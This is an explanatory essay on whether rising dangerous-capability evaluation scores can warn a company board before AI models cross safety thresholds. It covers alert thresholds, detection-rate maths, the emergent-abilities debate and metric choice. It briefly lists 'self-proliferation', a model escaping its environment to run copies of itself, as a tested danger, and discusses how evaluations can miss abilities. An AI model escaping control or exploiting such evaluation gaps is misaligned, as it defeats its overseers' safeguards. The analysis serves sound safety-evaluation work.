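# Capability jumps, smooth trends and how much warning AI evaluations can give a board

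## Whether rising test scores can warn a board in time

Companies that build the most capable AI models test new ones for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. A high enough result should trigger stronger safeguards, or a halt. The tests are also meant to give early warning. If the score climbs from one model to the next, the people in charge can prepare before it reaches the level they worry about. Researchers disagree about how well this works, largely because they disagree about whether abilities arrive gradually or in jumps.

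A company director who sees a test score rise over three or four releases has to decide what to infer from it. A hypothetical company, for example, releases a model every six months and runs the same set of hacking tasks on each. The last four models solved 10, 22, 35 and 48 percent of the tasks, and the company has decided that it will need much stronger safeguards at 80 percent. The score has risen by about 13 points per release and has 32 points to go, so a director who extends the trend in a straight line would expect it to reach 80 percent in two and a half releases, or roughly fifteen months. Whether the director should believe that estimate depends on what the test measures and on several assumptions behind the straight line.

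### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) distinguish it from an alignment evaluation, which examines whether the model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. They list nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", meaning the model's ability to escape its local environment and run copies of itself elsewhere. A director can therefore learn from a capability score what the model could do in the wrong hands, but not whether it is inclined to cause harm.

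The tests differ a good deal in cost and realism. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes question sets that a computer can mark, long written tasks such as drafting a laboratory protocol, and studies of how much better people perform with a model's help. Other tests are agent tasks, in which the model works by itself in a simulated environment. For hacking, that environment can be a "cyber range", a mock company network that the model has to take over. The range in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) has stronger security controls than an earlier one, and its builders did not deliberately include a way in.

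Even one test can yield quite different scores. The institute's earlier range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack that would take a human about 20 hours. AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A board paper could truthfully give the score as 69 percent, the average share of steps completed, or 30 percent, the share of attempts that finished the attack.

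Either figure is best read as a minimum. A model may fail a task it could do because the testers gave it poor tools, too little time or a clumsy prompt. Testers try to prevent this with scaffolding, software around the model that lets it use tools and break a job into steps, but AISI acknowledges that its results may generally underestimate what models can do at their best.

### Scale, loss and single abilities

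The hope of projecting a score forward owes much to a regularity in how models learn. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, a stage called pretraining. The pretraining loss is the model's average error at this task, so lower is better. Scale is the size of the training run, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), data or computation. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that links the two. The best-known version, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022 under the name Chinchilla, has this form:

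L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. In the original fit α was about 0.34, so ten times as many parameters cut the second term by a little more than half. The curve is smooth, so a developer can fit it to small, cheap runs and estimate the loss of a large one before paying for it.

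A board cares about whether the model can break into a power company, not about its loss. Loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, and predicting very little of that text depends on knowing how to chain two software flaws into a working attack. Even a sudden improvement in that skill might not visibly bend the loss curve, so a smooth scaling law is compatible with either a smooth or a sudden rise in a hacking score.

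Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the size of the pretraining run, such as later training and scaffolding. On a standard software-engineering test in late 2024, AISI found that the best outside scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent over the best model with a minimal set-up. A rise in scores over four releases may have several of these causes at once.

### Thresholds and lead time

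A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a company has said it will require stronger safeguards or stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' published policies from the evaluation group METR, treats such thresholds as a shared component. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes them as the most common kind of threshold in these policies but acknowledges that capability is only an indirect proxy for risk.

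Unlike the invented company with its 80 percent line, real companies rarely write the threshold as a score. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to a severe outcome, then sets the threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to get there. For hacking, the threshold is the ability to give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Somebody then has to decide what test result corresponds to that ability. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observed that in mid-2025 xAI was the only company whose policy named the particular tests it would use, and even xAI had not fixed the scores that would trigger a response.

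An alert threshold is a level that a company sets below a capability threshold to get notice before a model reaches the higher one. Google sets its alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than its capability thresholds, to catch a model that might reach a capability threshold before the next full assessment. Once a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close the danger is and draws up a response plan, which may include moving the alert threshold if the model is still far from the capability threshold. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory uses a similar pair in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as intolerable levels. There is less agreement on how wide the gap should be. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, which concerns a hypothetical government-led programme, asks for a "significant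 buffer" between abilities that staff must report and abilities that trigger a pause, which sounds much wider than Google's gap.

There is a mathematical reason for wanting some room. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, place danger on a single scale and assume that testers take the highest level any test has demonstrated as their estimate. A test for a level the model has not reached always fails, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive all along the scale, the chance that they have revealed the crossing of a threshold T is

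1 − exp(−r(y − T))

where y is the model's true level, at or above T, and r is the sensitivity of the tests. At the moment of crossing, y equals T and the chance is zero. Detection of the capability threshold itself always comes late in this model.

If the alert threshold is set d points below the capability threshold, the chance that the alert has gone off by the time the model becomes dangerous is 1 − exp(−rd). Suppose the tests understate the model's capability by five points on average, which corresponds to r = 0.2. An alert set five points below the capability threshold would then go off in time with a probability of 63 percent, and one set ten points below with a probability of 86 percent. These figures are only a guide to why the margin matters, because real dangers do not fall on a single scale and real tests sometimes overstate capability.

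Lead time is the time between the first usable warning and the crossing of the capability threshold. If the invented company had set its alert threshold at 45 percent, the fourth model would have crossed it, and the ruler would give a lead time of fifteen months. A result that sits with the testing team for a quarter is not yet a usable warning, so the delay shortens the lead time. Later calculations show how many months of warning a trend gives under different assumptions.

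According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think were the first to reach the alert threshold for hacking. Gemini 3 Pro also reached it, but Google judged that the model had not reached the higher capability threshold. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 challenges in an older set of hard problems and 0 of 13 in a newer set. A director can see that the model has reached the alert threshold, but neither score shows how far it is from the capability threshold.

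The same report shows that the standard for judging models can change. Deep Think had also reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Gemini 3 Pro did not, but Google had revised its framework in between to reflect real-world harm more closely. The revision may well be an improvement, but a director who read the two results as a trend would be comparing results judged by different standards.

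### The early-warning argument

The idea that evaluations can give advance notice is about as old as the proposals for running them. Shevlane and colleagues recommend that before a large training run, developers study weaker models, both earlier releases and small experimental ones, for warning signs and try to forecast the results of the planned run. Developers would then test at intervals during training. If the results are worrying, they can delay or pause the run, change the training method, or train a smaller model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) likewise suggests that evaluation results could inform predictions before training, so that developers can avoid training models with certain dangerous abilities. Yet Shevlane and colleagues also note at the start of their paper that AI systems have tended to show new abilities that are hard to forecast. Evaluations can still give advance notice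 despite this, but only under certain conditions.

The argument needs four premises:

1. *Gradual change.* The ability grows by degrees, so that some models have part of it before any model has a dangerous amount.
2. *Measurement.* Some test registers this growth before the dangerous level.
3. *Extrapolation.* Analysts can project the test's trend with bounded error. The forecast may miss, but by no more than a margin they can state in advance.
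4. *Timing.* The company tests often enough, and responds fast enough, to use the notice.

If all four hold, a rising score warns the board in time. The director with the ruler was relying on all four, and the conclusion fails if any one is false.

Suppose gradual change is false, and the ability to run a complete attack is absent from the company's fourth model and fully present in its fifth. Even excellent tests, run every week on the fourth model, would not detect it. The 48 percent would reflect other, easier skills. The next two premises would also fail, because they concern gradual growth that never happened.

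Measurement can fail even when the ability grows quite steadily. If the tasks are too hard, every model scores zero until the ability is well advanced. Tasks that are too easy lead to saturation, where every model scores near the top and further growth barely changes the scores. Google's two sets of challenges come close to showing both problems together. A model could be considerably better than Gemini 3 Pro and still score 12 of 12 on the old set and 0 of 13 on the new one. Even when the tasks are of suitable difficulty, weak scaffolding can keep a model from showing what it can do.

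Even when growth is real and visible, the projection can be wrong. A straight line through the four scores gives fifteen months, but four points can't rule out a curve that steepens and reaches 80 percent at the next release. AISI reports that success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over 10 percent in early 2024 to 50 percent in 2025, but also warns readers not to treat its trends as a forecast. The board needs to know the earliest plausible date for the crossing, rather than the exact date, and that earliest date must be further off than the time its preparations will take. The fifteen-month estimate would still be useful if it were off by three months either way, but if it were off by a year, the crossing could come in three months.

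A correct forecast can also arrive too late to help. If protecting the model's weights (the files that contain what it has learned) against theft takes eighteen months, fifteen months of notice is not enough. Infrequent testing can also delay a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) treats realistic testing timelines and leading indicators of new abilities as part of planning an assessment. Google conducts a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model, runs lighter checks on later versions, and says it may test more often if progress is reducing its safety buffer. Bova and colleagues point out that competition can keep a company from acting even on a good estimate.

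Strength in one premise can partly make up for weakness in another. A wide gap between the two thresholds makes a poor forecast less harmful, and a company with its safeguards ready in advance can tolerate a late alarm. The premise that scores rise gradually is harder to do without. If a single release takes the score from below 45 percent to above 80, it crosses both thresholds at once, and a more accurate projection of the earlier scores would not have helped. The company might still be protected by expert judgement, by reports of misuse after release, or by strong safeguards installed well before they were needed, but not by the rising score.

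Some researchers hold that at least some abilities appear abruptly at scale, so they do not expect to predict those abilities by extrapolating from weaker models. Others think abilities improve gradually and the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, a measurement problem that a better choice of score might fix.

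## The claim that abilities appear abruptly at scale

The view that abilities appear abruptly is usually traced to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a survey by researchers mostly at Google. It defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and added that such an ability could not be predicted just by extrapolating from the smaller models. If that holds for a dangerous ability, four rising scores may not warn a director that it is about to appear. The models in the survey are now old, and current models could easily handle all of its examples, but researchers still use its definition.

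### The evidence from 2022

Wei and colleagues gathered published results for several families of language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. A family is a set of models of different sizes trained in much the same way. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question.

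"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" graphed each ability with one point per model. The vertical axis showed the score, and the horizontal axis showed training computation in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), on a scale where each step multiplies the amount by the same factor. The paper counted an ability as emergent if scores stayed near the level of random guessing up to some scale and then rose well above that level. Plotting parameters instead of computation gave similar shapes, because developers had mostly increased the two together.

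One example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is an arithmetic test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs (13 billion parameters), and LaMDA models until about 10^23 FLOPs (68 billion parameters). Only the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored above chance on four- and five-digit addition and subtraction.

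Another was Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing when given one solved example. GPT-3's developers reasonably suspected that the model's design was the cause, and they proposed training a different kind of model of similar size. PaLM later scored above chance without that change, at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs. A testing team could make the same mistake with a flat hacking score and blame the model's design when more scale would be enough.

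It is harder to say how abrupt these jumps were, because the models were few and far apart in scale. The table uses the training figures that Wei and colleagues list.

| Ability | Family | Last model near chance | First model above chance | Increase in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 2 times |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 14 times |
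| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9 times |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43 times |

No GPT-3 model had between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so a score that rose steadily over that range would leave the same two points on the graph as one that jumped at a single size. The Gopher exam result is even weaker evidence of a jump, because it spans a 43-fold increase, over which the score could have followed almost any path.

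This may not reassure a board much. If a company's next model uses 14 times the computation of its last one, nobody will see a steady improvement between the two unless somebody tests models in between or tests the new one during training, as Shevlane and colleagues recommend.

The scale at which an ability appears can also change. On 14 tasks, the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models performed near randomly, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better, even though it was smaller and was trained with less computation. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. So a company can't assume that a later model lacks an ability just because it is smaller than the first model that had it.

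### How common the jumps were

Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that researchers contributed to test what language models could do. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023), the BIG-bench organisers found "breakthroughs", or rapid and dramatic jumps in performance, on about 5 percent of the tasks.

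Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand and judged a much higher share to be emergent, nearly a third. They listed 25 tasks as emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA and about 42 more with PaLM. They classified just under 60 as rising smoothly. Two of the researchers had to agree on every task labelled emergent, but they acknowledged that "near-random" is a matter of judgement.

They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task jumped. Arithmetic is the best-known example of a jump, but a relatively low share of arithmetic tasks were emergent. "Modified arithmetic" was on the emergent list, while "simple arithmetic" was on the smooth one. A director therefore can't tell from the general type of a skill whether its score will rise smoothly.

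The BIG-bench team also proposed a formula for telling the two patterns apart, which Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, set out as follows. Put the scores in order of model size, and call the change from each model to the next a step. Let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the lowest score belongs to the larger model. Then

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

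breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

One very large step greatly raises the mean but barely affects the median, so a curve with a single leap has low linearity and high breakthroughness. Suppose six models score 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent on one task. Every step is 10 and I is 50, so both measures equal 5. If the same models score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 51 percent on another task, I is still 50, but linearity falls to about 2.4 and breakthroughness rises to 50.

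The formula describes a jump well once it has happened, but it gives no warning. After five models, both of these invented tasks would have had linearity and breakthroughness scores of 4. The formula also doesn't account for how far apart the models are in scale, so a wide gap between models can make a task look like a breakthrough.

### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

A few months before the survey by Wei and colleagues, a team at Anthropic described the same pattern as a safety problem. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that a model's overall loss falls predictably with scale, while specific abilities can appear without warning. It compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a particular day.

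Their figures for three-digit addition give more detail on GPT-3's jump. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right. The 13-billion model got 8 percent right and the 175-billion model 80 percent. An alert set at 5 percent would have given some warning, because the 13-billion model would have triggered it. But the next model, trained with 14 times the computation, could already do most of the sums.

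The predictability of general performance also affects safety. Ganguli and colleagues argue that scaling laws make a large training run a less risky investment, because the developer knows roughly how much the model will improve overall. Companies then have good commercial reasons to build the next model before anyone knows which specific abilities it will have.

### What "emergent" means in complexity science

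Scientists who study complex systems used the word "emergence" in a different sense long before language models existed. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, illustrate this sense with fluids. In principle one could describe water by tracking every molecule, but pressure and total mass are enough to predict how it flows. At a minimum, emergence in this sense means that one can predict a system's behaviour from a few large-scale quantities, without the small-scale detail, and it need not involve an abrupt change.

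On this view, a jump in a test score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that works only once its last component is in place. Its performance then jumps, but nothing has emerged. To show emergence in a language model, researchers would have to find inside it a compressed representation that explains the new behaviour. A possible example is a small model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which appeared to form an internal picture of the board. Scale played no part in that result, and Krakauer and colleagues regard even this evidence as uncertain. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, disagrees and holds that the abilities of these networks are emergent in the same way as other complex natural phenomena.

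A board can leave that dispute to the specialists, because an ability could be emergent in this older sense and still give years of notice. Some researchers combine the two senses. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) reserves the word for cases where performance improves suddenly, several tasks improve together, and the model has at that point learned a precise structure in its data. If dangerous abilities arrived like that, a company could not count on scores on easier, related tests to rise first.

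### Three claims in one word

Even among people who study language models, the word covers several claims. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the 2022 definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the survey plainly relies on both. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts suddenness into the definition itself. Three claims need separating:

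- *Absent, then present*: smaller models lack the ability and larger ones have it.
- *Sharp*: most of the improvement happens within a narrow range of scale.
- *Unpredictable*: people who had only the smaller models could not have forecast it.

A sharp change can still be predictable, as when water boils at a known temperature. The jump in GPT-3's ability to do three-digit addition may have been predictable too. CSET reports that the model's accuracy on individual digits improved smoothly, and that researchers could use this to predict the jump in complete answers. They did so only after the jump was known, but a developer who had tracked digit accuracy from the start might have anticipated it.

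If an ability appears abruptly, there may be no model with a moderate amount of it, which threatens the premise of gradual change. The timing premise also becomes harder to meet, because the company has to test at smaller intervals of scale to catch the rise. If the company knew the threshold, it could still prepare, but the warning would come from understanding the task rather than from the trend in scores.

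An ability can also grow slowly without anyone forecasting it. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models of increasing size to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend, a task they thought no language model should perform. Accuracy rose with size, without any great leap, and reached 63 percent in the largest model, compared with 66 percent for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program. The models' errors also became more racially biased. The developers had not set out to build this ability, and no routine test would have shown it.

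For the early-warning argument, this is a failure of measurement. If anyone had been collecting the scores, an analyst could probably have drawn a reasonable trend through them. A company could miss a dangerous ability in the same way if none of its tests measure it, even if the ability grows gradually.

Forecasters can also be wrong about tasks they follow. CSET describes a forecasting competition in which participants in 2021 greatly underestimated how well models would do on certain tasks by 2022. Their forecasts a year later were much more accurate. How unpredictable an ability is therefore depends partly on the forecasters and their methods, and can change even if the models stay the same.

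### A score that fell before it rose

The hardest case for extrapolation is hindsight neglect, a task in which a model reads about a bet and decides whether taking it was a good decision, given the odds. Suppose someone accepts a 90 percent chance of losing $100 for a 10 percent chance of winning $20, and happens to win. Taking the bet was still a bad decision. But in all the solved examples in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose, so a model can learn the wrong rule and judge by the result.

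The task won a prize in a public contest for tests on which larger models do worse. The organisers checked the entries on models from several companies, covering five orders of magnitude of training computation (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023). On most of the winning tasks, larger models did worse in the majority of model families. An analyst would have had much better evidence for a downward trend than the invented company's four scores give for an upward one.

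OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that accuracy on hindsight neglect declined in earlier models but recovered in GPT-4. Most of the models tested in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) answered almost every question on the task correctly. McKenzie and colleagues concluded that even the direction of a trend in small models may not hold in larger ones.

OpenAI accurately predicted other GPT-4 results, including its final loss, from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and its success rate on a set of programming problems, from models that used at most a thousandth. The programming forecast excluded the 15 hardest problems, and the method worked only on problems that smaller models solved at least occasionally. OpenAI gave hindsight neglect as an example of something that remained hard to predict.

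This reversal is the clearest threat to the extrapolation premise, which requires a margin of error that analysts can state in advance. Any reasonable margin around the falling line would have excluded it. A board watching a dangerous skill follow the same path would have seen several reassuring results in a row, each making the decline look better established. All-or-nothing scoring also does not easily explain the decline, because the contest measured it with the probability the models gave to the right answer. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei later called the reversal a strong example of emergence. Still, this is one unusual task, built around misleading examples, and it does not show that hacking scores are likely to behave the same way.

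### Whether the ability was really absent

The remaining claim is the 2022 definition itself, that the ability is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. This claim alone poses little threat to early warning. CSET compares such models to professional basketball players, who have abilities they lacked at age five and acquired through years of small improvements. Almost any skill meets this definition if the smallest model is small enough.

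It is hard to establish that a model lacks an ability, because a model that scores at chance may have some of the ability without the test registering it. Wei and colleagues found signs of this in their own data. For six BIG-bench tasks, they looked at the loss on the correct answers as well as the usual scores. On all six, the loss improved with scale among smaller LaMDA models whose scores were still close to random.

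Wei and colleagues did not think this explained the jumps. On three tasks where the model had to write out its answer, the loss began to improve faster at about the scale where the score began to rise sharply. On three written-answer tasks that could be scored in several ways, the scores that gave partial credit also rose abruptly. Although the loss showed that the smaller models were improving, Wei and colleagues could not use it to predict the scale at which scores would rise above chance.

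## The argument that the jumps come from the metric

A test score can stay at zero while a model gets steadily better at the task. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps Wei and colleagues had collected came from all-or-nothing metrics, which made gradual improvement look sudden. Exact match, for example, scores an answer 1 if every character is right and 0 otherwise. A continuous metric changes a little when the model's output probabilities change a little.

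If the jumps come from the metric, the assumption that capabilities change gradually is safer to rely on than the 2022 graphs suggest. The weakness would be in how capabilities are measured, which a testing team can improve.

### How a smooth error rate can look like a jump

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits. The explanation rests on three assumptions:

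1. The model's error on each token falls smoothly as scale grows.
2. An answer of k tokens counts as correct only if all k tokens are right.
3. Errors are independent, so a mistake on one token makes a mistake on the next neither more nor less likely.

Schaeffer and colleagues take the first assumption from scaling laws. In their illustration, a model with N parameters has a loss on each token of

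loss = (c/N)^a

where c and a are positive constants. This is simpler than the Chinchilla formula. It ignores the amount of training data and leaves out the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, which is reasonable for sums with a single right answer. They do not insist on this exact formula, only on a smooth fall.

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. The probability p of getting one token right is therefore exp(−loss), and the probability of getting all k right is

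success = p^k = exp(−k(c/N)^a)

A continuous alternative is to count the wrong tokens. The average count is k(1 − p), which falls in direct proportion to the error rate per token.

The same reasoning applies to a task with many steps. Suppose a task has 32 steps, like AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones, and each new model makes half as many errors per step as the one before.

| Error per step | Average number of wrong steps out of 32 | Attempts with every step right |
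|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5.1 | 0.4% |
| 8% | 2.6 | 7% |
| 4% | 1.3 | 27% |
| 2% | 0.6 | 52% |
| 1% | 0.3 | 72% |

The table is an illustration, not a model of the real attack. It assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that a single error ruins the attempt.

The second model makes 2.6 fewer mistakes per attempt than the first, the largest reduction in the table, but full success rises by less than 7 points. The fourth model makes only 0.6 fewer mistakes than the third, but full success rises by 25 points. A director who saw only the right-hand column would think that progress was slow at first and fast later.

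Schaeffer and colleagues add that small tests and a shortage of large models make the rise look even more abrupt. If the testers gave the first model 100 attempts, it would have more than two chances in three of never succeeding, in which case the board would see a score of zero. A company that had trained only the first and fourth models would see full success go from 0.4 to 52 percent in one release.

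The steepness of the rise also depends on how fast the error per token falls. The explanation therefore accounts for only part of some jumps, such as GPT-3's from 8 to 80 percent on three-digit addition. The formula implies that the loss per token fell by a factor of about 11, whatever the length of the answer. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34, the 13-fold increase in parameters would have cut the loss by a factor of only 2.4, and accuracy would have reached about 35 percent.

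The comparison is rough, because the exponent comes from different models and from text in general. Exact match exaggerated the rise, but the comparison still suggests that GPT-3 was getting better at the digits of sums much faster than at predicting text overall.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their account on the GPT-3 family, whose models the public could query. Four sizes were available in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, accuracy on four- or five-digit answers jumped as earlier papers had described.

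The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer. On that metric, the same models improved steadily with size.

They also tried keeping exact match as the metric and writing more questions. A test with 100 questions cannot distinguish a success rate of 0.1 percent from zero, but a much larger one can. With the larger test sets, even the smallest models scored above chance on both tasks. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k predicts.

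In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) are not persuaded that the jump disappeared. They point out that the graph for the larger test sets has a logarithmic vertical axis, so a rise from 10 to 100 percent takes up the same space as a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 percent. They also doubt that token edit distance measures arithmetic ability. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000.

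The complaint about the axis is fair if the question is whether there was a large rise. It matters less for early warning, where it is useful to know that the small models' success rates were above zero and growing. The gap between models is a more serious limitation, as it was with the 2022 graphs. The largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

For their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at which metrics produced the jumps in BIG-bench. They reasoned that a real jump in ability should show up under any sensible metric. They applied the breakthroughness formula to the published results and found possible jumps under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics. They also checked the list of emergent tasks that Wei had labelled by hand. More than 92 percent of those jumps appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice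 grade gives 1 if the model puts the highest probability on the right option and 0 otherwise.

That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those two metrics. If most did, most jumps would appear under them even if the metrics did not cause them. Berti and colleagues also object to the formula's cutoff, a score above 100. The formula would give only 8.5 to four models that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent on a task, although most people would call that a jump. However, the hand-labelled list does not depend on the cutoff, and it shows the same pattern.

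Stronger evidence comes from changing the metric on particular tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues used the published outputs of Google's LaMDA models to rescore tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice grade metric. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which for a question with two possible outcomes is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right one.

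Multiple-choice questions need a slightly different explanation, because the model only has to pick one option, not get a long chain of tokens right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the simplest version, in which a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of scale and the test records only whether that score has passed a fixed threshold. With two options, a model that raises its probability for the correct one from 49 to 51 percent goes from a grade of 0 to a grade of 1. A whole test will jump only if the model crosses the threshold on many questions at about the same scale.

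In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to make sudden abilities appear in ordinary image models, where researchers had not reported any, by scoring the models harshly. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply. Networks that classified handwritten characters or digits showed similar jumps when they got credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly.

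Miranda, in AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), compared this to an intervention in which the experimenter changes one variable and observes the effect. The demonstration shows convincingly that a harsh metric is enough to create a jump, but not that harsh metrics created the jumps in language models, since different causes can produce graphs of the same shape. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this, writing that some reported jumps appear to be mirages and that nothing in their paper rules out real ones.

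### Wei's reply: exact success is often what matters

In their original survey, Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact match on long answers could "disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They still called this at best an incomplete explanation, partly because many jumps occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. The LaMDA result partly answers that objection. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports jumps on two sets of exam questions that still appear under the Brier score, and other researchers have found separate clusters of successful and failed training runs under continuous metrics.

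After the mirage paper appeared, Wei made the broader objection that for many tasks people want exact success. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. On this view, a smooth graph of token edit distance does not remove the jump, because users still find that the next model can add when the previous one couldn't.

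Wei also said that a substitute metric would be very valuable if it let researchers predict exact success, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of this. Finding a smooth metric after the jump does not forecast anything. With many metrics to choose from, a researcher who already knows the outcome can usually find one that looks smooth.

A serious objection to the early-warning argument is that the tests in the mirage paper mostly rescored known results. They did not use small models to forecast a larger model's performance and then check the forecast.

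OpenAI registered its forecast of GPT-4's success at programming before training ended, so it could not choose the metric to fit the result. The metric was the average logarithm of the pass rate. Using the logarithm may work because the logarithm of p^k is k times the logarithm of p, which turns a sharply bending curve into one that is much easier to extend. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and forecast each separately. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, which are the ones a board would most want to know about.

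In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) agreed with Wei that a substitute metric doesn't explain a sudden rise in exact success. They therefore kept exact success as their metric but measured it much more finely, which let them measure progress on harder problems. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a problem until it succeeds, up to about 100,000 times. If the first success comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000, where an ordinary test would record zero.

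The researchers trained a series of models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to forecast the performance of a model with 2.4 billion. On a standard programming test, they predicted a success rate of 5.987 percent, and the actual rate was 5.990 percent. Other forecasts were less accurate. On a task of naming films from emojis, they predicted 0.31 percent and the actual rate was 0.26 percent. The models were all very small, and the largest had less than twice as many parameters as the next largest, so the forecasts covered only a small increase in size. But they show that researchers can sometimes predict how often a larger model will get a task exactly right from smaller models' successes, even when those are too rare for an ordinary test to detect.

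Hu and colleagues also found a limit to this when they tested eight tasks in which the model had to learn an odd pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success grew faster with scale than their formula allowed. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts, so there were too few measurements to tell.

Having many steps does not explain the faster growth. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the formula, success on the whole task should grow more slowly than the formula predicts, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest that a larger model may contain several internal methods for a task, with a better one taking over as the model grows. This hypothesis fitted the curves well, but they did not check it by examining the models' internal workings.

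Finer measurement also takes longer when the ability is dangerous. A model can write a short programming answer in seconds and a computer can mark it, but an attempt at a long hacking task may take hours. A model that succeeds about 0.4 percent of the time needs about 265 attempts on average to succeed once, and a testing team may have time for only ten.

### Harm that depends on every step

Wei's point about addition also applies to some dangers. An attack on a company network that fails at the last step may never give the attacker control. If harm requires completing the whole chain, the right-hand column of the table tracks the danger, and its rapid rise is real. A testing team can't remove that rise by choosing a gentler metric, but it can use the step-level score to see the rise coming.

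Suppose a director knows only that full success was 0.4 percent for the first model and 7 percent for the second. If the director extended a straight line through those two figures, they would predict 13 or 14 percent for the third. Someone who also knew that the error per step had halved, and expected it to halve again, would predict 27 percent.

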